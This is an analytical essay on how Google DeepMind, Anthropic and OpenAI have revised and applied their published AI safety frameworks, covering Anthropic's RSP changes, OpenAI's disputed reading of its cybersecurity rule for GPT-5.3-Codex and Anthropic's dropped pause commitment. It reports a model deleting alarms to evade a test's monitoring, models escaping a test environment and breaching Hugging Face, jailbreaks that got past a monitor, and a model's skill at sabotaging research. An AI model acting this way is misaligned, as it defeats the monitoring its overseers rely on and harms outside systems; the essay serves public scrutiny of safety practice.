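
| Model | First access outside Google | First published safety results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, upgraded | 12 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 7 days |
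| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, limited | By 13 October 2026 | 13 days at most |

The last row is uncertain because Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, gives only the date of each card's latest update, so an earlier version may have accompanied the limited release. The index has no separate card for Gemini 3 Deep Think.

Full reports have been much rarer than model cards. In late July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page still listed only one, for Gemini 3 Pro. Omitting a full report is often reasonable for smaller models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (December 2025) explicitly relied on the Gemini 3 Pro results because Flash was the weaker model. Google could not make that argument for the upgraded Deep Think, which was stronger than the model it had tested.

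Google returned to a long report with Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing and on whether the model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms in them. The first card of April 2025 had not mentioned outside testers. Critics had asked for this change, but the law had also changed. By April 2026 Google was using its framework to meet some of its regulatory obligations, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which also found that the new version explains more clearly when Google reassesses updated models.

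Google also limited who could use Argon at first because of safety concerns, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This would count as a constraint if Google did it to comply with its framework but, as with Anthropic's Mythos, the restriction alone doesn't show whether it did. Not every delay at Google is about safety. In July 2026 the company postponed Gemini 3.5 Pro because the model had missed internal goals for coding, according to Pal's *Google’s next Gemini upgrade might not arrive as soon as expected* (2026).

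## Anthropic's changes to its definitions in spring 2025

Anthropic keeps every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, so anyone can compare them. In May 2025, outsiders found that the company had dropped a promise to plan ahead for more dangerous models. They also found that it had narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

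### The promise to define ASL-4

In the first version of the policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic described in detail AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which covered its models at the time, and ASL-3, the next level up. It put off defining ASL-4 but promised to "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models", and to stay one level ahead in the same way after that. For ASL-4, it had to provide a description of the dangerous capabilities and a set of "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to them.

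The deadline mattered because it required Anthropic to write the rules for a dangerous model before it had one to sell. A developer that has already seen a model's scores can set the limit just above them.

Anthropic removed its promise to define ASL-4 tests in advance before it acknowledged doing so. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024 without the promise. The changelog at the end lists eleven changes but not this one, although Anthropic undertook in the same document to record "any differences from the prior draft" whenever it changed the policy. In the closest entry, Anthropic explained that it would no longer rely on tests specified in advance, because these might miss new dangers or prove too cautious, and because its best tests changed often. The promise fits badly with that approach, but Anthropic did not say so.

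Anthropic acknowledged this on 31 March 2025, in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). It wrote in the changelog that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment. It said that doing so would add "unnecessary complexity" because capability thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

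| Version | What Anthropic promised to define | By when |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | ASL-4 capabilities and "warning sign evaluations" | Before first training an ASL-3 model |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Thresholds that would require ASL-4 safeguards | In time to check an ASL-3 model against them before deployment |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Any thresholds for which the upgraded safeguards would be too weak | "In parallel with upgrading" the safeguards |

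Under all three versions, Anthropic had to consider the next level before it released a model at the current one. Under the later versions, it could wait to do this until it already had the model and wanted to sell it.

Anthropic also keeps a shorter history of changes on its website, which more people are likely to read than the last page of a PDF. In the entry for version 2.1, Anthropic describes the new commitment but does not mention the one it replaced.

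In comments on the company's announcement of the October revision, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, critics complained that Anthropic had replaced fixed triggers, such as a model passing at least half of a set of autonomy tasks, with the judgement of its own leaders. They also objected that early signs of an ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggered ASL-3. Anthropic had listed both changes in the changelog. The promise about ASL-4, which it had not listed, seems to have attracted little notice until the following May.

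### Had Anthropic defined ASL-4?

On 22 May, the day Opus 4 came out, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely reported in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Anthropic was treating the model as ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4, even though it had promised in 2023 that it would. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, repeated the charge online the same day and pointed out the gap in the website's history. Samin dated the change to the previous two months, when Anthropic recorded it, but Anthropic had removed the wording in October. He concluded that nobody could trust Anthropic's commitments where they conflicted with its commercial interests.

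Before Lovely published, a spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and referred him to the October 2024 revision and the archive of past versions. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

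An Anthropic employee replied to Samin more bluntly that the charge was false. The employee wrote that the policy included the thresholds as CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4. According to the employee, the company had tested Opus 4 for both before release and found that it reached neither, and the system card described the tests.

These replies refuted the broad charge. Anthropic had published its CBRN-4 threshold seven weeks before the launch. A model reaches that threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic gives the example of raising a team with the skills of new PhD biologists to nearly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Samin apologised and retracted his claim. Lovely amended his article to include Anthropic's second response, and to note that Anthropic had discussed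 the change in a redline, a marked-up copy showing alterations, which was available from the version history.

Even that correction shows how hard the change was to trace. The redline is for version 2.2, so it marks only changes from version 2.1. Lovely was presumably referring to the March changelog entry, which version 2.2 reprints. The website has no redline for version 2.0, the version that removed the promise.

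Lovely maintained a narrower criticism. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to produce tests as well as thresholds before training. It clearly had some ASL-4 tests by the time it released Opus 4, but neither reply addressed whether Anthropic had designed them before training the model past the ASL-3 warning signs.

Version 2.2 also identified which models would need ASL-4 safeguards without specifying those safeguards. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require them and planned to explain what they were "in a future update". This did not breach the 2023 promise, which, as Lovely quoted it, covered capabilities and tests.

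The employee's second example was also weaker than it looked. A model reaches AI R&D-4 when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Despite the 4 in its name, this threshold requires only ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. ASL-4 security isn't required until AI R&D-5, when AI dramatically speeds up progress in the field. The employee agreed that the terminology was confusing.

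Lovely himself thought the change was minor compared with what other leading companies had recently done. He was bothered that Anthropic had used the word "commit" and then treated the commitment as a draft. His assessment seems right. Anthropic did much of the work the promise was meant to ensure, but it removed the deadline without saying so at the time.

### Fewer insiders to guard against

One part of ASL-3 covers misuse of the model by customers. The other, the security standard, covers theft of the model's weights, which a thief could run without Anthropic's filters. The standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most would-be thieves, including criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees.

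In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, Anthropic rewrote a footnote that limits which employees count. The changelog lists no other change.

| | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will guard against | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Outside the standard | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
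| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Not defined | Having access to "systems that process model weights", or being able to request it for a limited time |

The old exclusion covered someone like a skilled agent of a foreign government. The new one is based on access, so it also covers an ordinary engineer who can request the weights for an hour and decides to keep a copy.

Anthropic's earlier security plans make the exclusion look even wider. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding description of how it meant to meet ASL-3. It planned to replace permanent high-level access to the weights with temporary access for staff who gave a reason and got a colleague's approval. Under version 2.2, the exclusion covers anyone who can request access this way. Anthropic may have kept all of these controls, but it no longer promised that they would stop a determined employee.

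Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, drew attention to the amendment on 23 May, the day after the launch. He argued that outsiders could not tell how many people it covered, because Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights. If the phrase meant any way of working with the weights except through a locked-down interface, it could cover a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that a company could leave these people out and still be highly protected against organised criminals, who commonly break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access.

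Anthropic called the amendment "a minor revision" on its website and gave its reasons in the changelog. It argued that the biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. This is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on nearly any request, than through theft. Anthropic also argued that few employees could steal the model, so they add little to the risk. It worried mainly that a model that could do a junior researcher's job might sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

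Greenblatt disputed both arguments. He wrote that a stolen model might not stay with the thief and could spread widely as models became more valuable and people got better at drawing out their abilities. A less careful developer that obtained an automated researcher could use it to speed up its own work. ASL-3 security would also have to suffice until a model reached the next threshold, and he estimated that AI might by then be making research about five times faster.

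Greenblatt was more sympathetic to the argument about biology, which was the one that applied to Opus 4. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that even Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model, had not reached the junior researcher threshold, though it admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had done so. The amendment therefore probably added little danger in May 2025. Greenblatt wrote that a temporarily lower level of security for Opus 4 did not seem like a big deal.

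The timing troubled Greenblatt more. Under the policy, Anthropic needed ASL-3 security as soon as it could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. If it was not ready, it had to use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those failed, it had to delete the weights. It also had to stop training any model of equal or greater ability until the security was in place. He suspected that Anthropic's defences met the new standard but not the old one, because he saw little other reason to change the standard that week.

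Greenblatt allowed for innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up, or a late security review might have found a gap that the company covered until it revised the policy. Anthropic had not explained why it made the change when it did. The public evidence does not settle whether Greenblatt's suspicion is correct, but if it is, Anthropic added a footnote to avoid an expensive delay, and the policy did not constrain the company.

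One reader defended last-minute changes in principle, arguing that a developer learns more about a danger as it approaches and may honestly conclude that a lower standard is enough. In the reader's view, a voluntary policy is useful mainly because it shows outsiders how a company currently weighs the risks. Greenblatt replied that outsiders can press for a better policy only if they have time to read it before the company applies it. The reader largely agreed and suggested that companies allow a public comment period before each change.

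### ASL-3 as a precaution

The release of Opus 4 also provides some of the best evidence that the policy affected what Anthropic did. In internal tests, the model was better than its predecessors at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Obsolete reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu". Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but it applied ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional action" because it could not clearly rule this out.

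The step was less optional than the word "precautionary" suggests. Since October 2024, seven months before the launch, Anthropic's published policy had required it to "act as though the model has surpassed" a threshold unless it could show that the model was well short of it. Anthropic's conduct in May closely matches this rule.

Anthropic also had the easier option of leaving its safeguards as they were. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a post Kaplan himself had held since October, decide whether the evidence is good enough to keep a model at ASL-2, and they could have decided that it put Opus 4 far enough below the threshold. Greenblatt thought that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were subject to different rules, were about as likely as Opus 4 to be over Anthropic's threshold but had much weaker protections.

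Anthropic's plans from October 2024 describe how the protections against misuse were supposed to work. They had four layers:

1. Anthropic would vet any partner that needed looser safeguards, for example for safety testing.
2. Classifiers, which are smaller AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, would read each request and score the answer while the main model was still writing it.
3. Slower checks would follow. A cheap model would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model for analysis.
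4. Staff would look for new jailbreaks, partly by paying outsiders to report them, and quickly retrain the classifiers to block them.

At launch, Anthropic said it had deployed classifiers aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with better jailbreak detection and rewards for people who found jailbreaks. ASL-3 also required stronger security. Planned measures included tighter control over which software staff could run, and fake copies of the weights to expose intruders.

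These measures took substantial resources, though only some of the figures are public. In its policy, Anthropic expected ASL-3 security and related work to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. Running classifiers on customers' conversations also takes computing power, and any false alarm blocks a legitimate user. But Anthropic aimed the filters at a narrow set of topics that few customers ask about, and neither the company's own account nor Lovely's suggests that it delayed the launch.

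This meets the definition of a constraint better than anything in xAI's or Google's record. Anthropic took a burdensome step that its published rule required, when its own leaders could have judged otherwise. It is less certain that publication made the difference, since managers this worried might have followed an unpublished version of the rule. But because the rule was public, they would have had to explain a decision to ignore it, and critics were plainly reading the text.

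The rule still left a lot to the company's judgement. Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic could rule out the same danger for weaker models such as Claude Sonnet 4, which it released the same day. Anthropic loosened other commitments in version 3.0, the 2026 rewrite, but still promised to keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

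### Lapses that Anthropic reported itself

Anthropic had also checked its own compliance before any of these critics did. When it published version 2.0 in October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of the "full letter" of the first version:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others that it considered better, without updating the policy, which on one reading it had to do.
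- In some tests it left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This can make a model look less dangerous than it is.
- In one area it did not design its tests to show that a model was a safe distance below the threshold. The policy called for a sixfold margin, measured in the computing power and better methods that go into training.

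Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. The three days were trivial, and the company said it had used them to improve the tests. The weak testing techniques were more serious, because the policy depends on knowing what a model can do. Outsiders would have struggled to discover them, so the disclosure is good evidence that someone at Anthropic was comparing its conduct with the published policy.

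Anthropic responded to three of the four requirements it had missed by loosening or removing them, though each change has a reasonable argument behind it. It doubled the interval between tests to six months, arguing that the shorter one had forced teams to rush. It replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates, because nobody could yet measure such a margin with confidence, and it stopped naming specific tests in the policy. For the missing techniques, it mainly promised to do better by tracking the gaps. Anthropic concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to keep better track of compliance.

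### What the criticism changed

The critics of May 2025 received explanations, and the exchange corrected errors they had made, but Anthropic did not restore either commitment. It published no further version of the policy until 24 February 2026, so the narrower insider standard stayed in force for the nine months after Greenblatt objected to it. Anthropic never reinstated its earlier promise about ASL-4.

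Both discoveries also came too late to affect the launch. Lovely's article appeared seven months after Anthropic removed the ASL-4 promise. Greenblatt found the security amendment after nine days, one day after Anthropic released Opus 4. The public cannot count on someone checking for such changes. Greenblatt wrote that this kind of criticism took a lot of time, and that he had kept some concerns about AI companies private for that reason.

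Anthropic has since documented its changes more fully. It has published a redline with each version from 3.1 to 3.4, and its website now describes some loosened requirements openly. In July 2026, for instance, Anthropic said it would share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance. The critics may have encouraged this openness, but they did not start it. Greenblatt was already using the redline for version 2.2 on 23 May 2025 and thanked the company for making its changes easy to see.

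Readers had a more direct effect in April 2026, when Anthropic rewrote two passages in version 3.0 that they had pointed out were unclear. One defined its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which readers could have taken to mean either faster progress overall or more productive researchers. Anthropic specified that it meant faster progress overall, and said that neither edit significantly changed the substance of the policy.

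## OpenAI's disputed reading of its own rules for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI and its critics argued in February 2026 about one row of a table in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which replaced the 2023 "Beta" version on 15 April 2025.

### The April 2025 rewrite

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Tracked capabilities | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
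| Test for release | Risk of medium or below once safeguards are in place | For a High model, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

OpenAI wrote that it dropped the two lower levels because they had played no part in how it ran its safety work. Outsiders lost little, since the company still promised to publish test results for its major releases. The more important change was to the test for release, where OpenAI replaced a ceiling on the remaining risk with a judgement about whether its safeguards are good enough. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, makes a recommendation, senior management accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. For Critical models, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, a rule it applied to its Astra model in August 2026.

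OpenAI dropped persuasion because it now tracked only capabilities that met five criteria. One is severity, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company judged that persuasion did not qualify. It said it would address political manipulation through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for campaigning, and its investigations of misuse. Under the framework, a model's persuasiveness alone can no longer delay its release.

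OpenAI also added an escape clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it attached three further conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

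The public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had used the clause. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because a second dangerous system may add little to the danger once a rival has released one. The worse the rival's conduct, the easier the condition is to meet. OpenAI can also make allowance for other systems without using the clause, because its Safety Advisory Group may consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. None of the three conditions applies to that decision.

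*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the new framework, praised its clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. The reviewer also welcomed its attention to misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) when OpenAI's own staff use the model. The old version had dealt with alignment in one "extremely frustrating" sentence. But the reviewer found the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate, and thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it said little about how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. The reviewer was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity, the only category in which a High rating triggers safeguards against misalignment.

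### The first model treated as High for hacking

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Codex, its coding agent, can work through long programming tasks with little supervision. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity. It defines a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

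OpenAI had not established that the model could do this. It had set warning lines on three tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to cross all of them. In the most realistic test, the model broke into 12 of 15 simulated networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it acted as if it had. Anthropic had taken the same precaution with Claude Opus 4. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for the precaution.

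The High rating affected the product. OpenAI describes months of work on safeguards against misuse by customers. It trained the model to refuse requests for attacks on other people's systems and built a two-stage monitor to screen conversations about hacking. Customers who often used the riskier abilities had to verify their identity, and OpenAI could send suspicious requests to a weaker model. The safeguards also inconvenienced legitimate users. On a deliberately hard set of examples, only 37% of the prompts that the monitor flagged were high-risk.

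Testers found six techniques that got past the monitor on every example OpenAI gave them, and Britain's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI judged that it could still release the model because it would also watch for suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses as people found them. Critics mostly accepted this but objected that OpenAI had left out a different safeguard, one meant to protect against the model itself.

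### Two readings of one row

The row for High cybersecurity describes the danger in one column and lists the measures OpenAI requires in another. These measures include safeguards "against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". The measures column adds no further condition, so on the plain reading, a model that OpenAI treats as High in cybersecurity needs these safeguards before large numbers of staff use it.

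OpenAI's reading relies on the neighbouring column, where it explains that a model able to get around its sandboxes and monitoring could stop the company from tracking every other risk. The explanation begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. If the safeguards exist to prevent a danger that arises only when a model has both abilities, OpenAI can argue that only such a model needs them.

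OpenAI gave this reading in a note near the end of the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that High cyber capability was enough by itself. It said it would clarify its intended meaning in future versions of the framework.

OpenAI's reading is consistent with the rule's purpose, but it fits the rest of the framework poorly. In a table of capabilities that need more research, OpenAI proposes that if a model with long-range autonomy is also High in any tracked category, the company should prepare a report on its safeguards against misalignment. That entry already covers a model that is both autonomous and good at hacking, so the requirement in the cybersecurity row adds much less if it also depends on autonomy. The April 2025 review is further evidence against OpenAI's reading, because its author took cybersecurity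 to be the trigger ten months before there was a release to dispute.

The plain reading did not require OpenAI to shelve the model. The framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments the company can use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. OpenAI could have accepted that the rule applied and made this argument in a formal report. It would have needed a way to test the argument and a pass mark, but it admitted in the system card that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding" for long-range autonomy.

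### Could the model work alone for long?

OpenAI's defence therefore depended on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, which the company could not measure well. Its spokesperson said that the model had not shown such autonomy on proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

The best independent support for OpenAI came from Irregular, a security company that tested the model before release. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, the model completed none of the scenarios that required planning and carrying out a multistage cyberattack. It often found a plausible way in, but then lost track of what it was doing or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong.

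Other evidence in the system card suggested that the model could work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI concluded from the simulated networks that the model had "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. The only substitute test OpenAI named was TerminalBench, in which a model carries out tasks on a computer by typing commands. According to thezvi, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on it, up from 64% for its predecessor and well ahead of Anthropic's newest model. A high score there does not prove that a model can run a campaign alone for days, but it makes the test hard to use as evidence that the model can't.

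One episode in testing resembled the danger described in the framework. OpenAI had instructed the model to break into a simulated network with an alarm system. The model set off too many alarms, and the system blocked it from finishing. It then found a key left in a log, used it to enter the system that stored the alarms, deleted them and completed the task. The model was following instructions to attack, so this is evidence of skill, not of bad intent. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model was unusually good at sabotaging AI research when told to, but rarely deceptive otherwise.

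OpenAI did have some protection against misalignment. For five months it had been running automated checks on its staff's use of Codex, and it took the results as a sign that the model was unlikely to misbehave. But the checks covered activity after the fact, and OpenAI conceded that they could not prevent harm well enough to meet its own standard for a safeguards report.

thezvi pointed out an inconsistency in how OpenAI treated doubt. When it could not rule out dangerous hacking ability, it assumed the worst. When it had no good test for autonomy, it assumed the model had little. OpenAI could answer that its framework has no formal threshold for autonomy and no rule about uncertainty there. Yet that gap was its own, and it had listed autonomy as needing better tests ten months earlier.

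### The accusation and the reply

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. Nolan (2026) reported on 10 February, in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, that the group alleged a breach of SB 53, the California law on published frameworks. The group also argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

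Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion, and thezvi reports that Adler found the company's explanations unconvincing. thezvi agreed and wrote that OpenAI had broken its framework. But he also thought the complaint was unfair in one respect, because critics were in effect punishing the company for making a good commitment and being open about not meeting it.

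OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law and repeated that the wording was ambiguous. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

The critics have the better reading, but OpenAI's is plausible enough that it could be sincere. Companies do draft rules badly, and the phrase about autonomy was in the document all along. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer, and by that standard OpenAI would lose. It noticed the problem before the release and could have published an amended framework first, with reasons, as the Seoul commitments allow. Instead it explained the rule in the same document that announced the model.

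Nobody outside OpenAI could have settled the question in time. The Safety Advisory Group resolves doubts about which models the framework covers, and the framework names no outside referee for other questions. British and American government testers had early access to the model, but OpenAI describes them testing its hacking ability and its filters, not checking compliance with the framework. The public also can't tell when the rule took effect, because the safeguards were due before large-scale use inside OpenAI. The company's engineers were using early versions of the model to debug its training, and that use was well under way by the time critics read the note.

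Publishing the framework still made a difference, because without the text the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare with the system card and OpenAI would have had no reason to explain itself. OpenAI wrote its note before any of these critics had seen the card, which suggests that someone at the company had checked the release against the framework and found a problem. But the disputed wording allowed OpenAI to deal with that problem by writing a paragraph, whereas a clearer rule might have forced it to delay the release.

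### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI kept treating new models as High in cybersecurity. According to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026), the company extended the safeguards against misuse to a general-purpose model for the first time.

OpenAI also moved its legal promises to a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which now serves as its framework under the California law. The Preparedness Framework continues as the company's own approach. The second of the new document's three cybersecurity tiers repeats the old definition of High almost word for word, but it comes with only a general promise of "appropriate" measures rather than a list of required safeguards. A critic who repeated the February complaint under California law would have much less text to rely on.

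The question of autonomy came up again in July, when OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks. The model had misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI restored limited access after adding monitoring that follows whole sequences of actions. It said the episode showed the value of gradual deployment.

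Days later, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, returned to the February dispute and asked where the safeguards were, since these models had worked alone for days and OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). The breach makes the February concern look well founded, but it doesn't prove that the disputed rule would have prevented the breach. Even on the plain reading, the rule covers large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could argue that a test run doesn't count as that.

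OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated the model (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI has since adopted rules much closer to what its critics wanted. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) requires detectors to inspect the internal activity of the company's strongest models at every step of training and testing that involves tools. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company attributed the change to the Hugging Face breach and to Astra's abilities, and did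 not mention the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI was slower to clarify the framework's text. In August it again promised to develop the framework further. On 1 September, nearly seven months after OpenAI had promised to make the framework's meaning more explicit, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement as the current framework.

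## Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version openly dropped the policy's central promise, which was to stop if Anthropic's safeguards were not ready, whereas OpenAI had kept its rule and argued about what it meant.

### What the old rule required

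Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy required Anthropic to pause if a model crossed a capability threshold before the matching safeguards existed.

The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor coming close to causing a global catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the US government to act. GovAI concludes that all the commitments were therefore conditional in principle, though few readers seem to have understood them that way.

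Anthropic dropped the promise before it had to choose between pausing and using the footnote, but that choice was getting closer. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that people at the company understood the next thresholds to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. He says its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

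### What replaced it

Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Pause, unless the escape clause applies | No general promise to pause; delay in two defined situations |
| Security against state-level thieves | Expected at the next thresholds | A recommendation for the industry |
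| A model could do a junior researcher's job | Anthropic must argue in writing that it has dealt with the risk of misalignment | No threshold at this level |
| Plans for future safeguards | Standards attached to thresholds | A public roadmap of goals, which Anthropic may revise |
| Accounts of overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |

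Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. According to GovAI, the company used to start from a high standard and could drop below it if competitors were lax, whereas it now starts from a lower standard and will exceed it if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

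Neither promise applies when a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic considers that situation likely, and it is the one in which a developer would be most tempted to cut corners. Karnofsky rated both the benefits and the drawbacks of these promises as "pretty low". He wrote that a company can rarely know how good its competitors' safeguards are, or even what their unreleased models can do.

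The Risk Reports add to Anthropic's obligations. In each one, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger because of competitors' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

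Version 3.0 required outside review of a report only if the report covered a highly capable model and Anthropic judged that it had redacted so much of the public version that readers could not assess the report's conclusions. GovAI objects that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

Version 3.0 also fits poorly with Anthropic's promise at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its threshold. Anthropic published its reasons for the change, as the Seoul text requires, but little of the promise seems to remain now that the company says it cannot commit to following its own safety recommendations unilaterally.

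### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one pauses while others continue, it says, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, similarly told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors pushed ahead.

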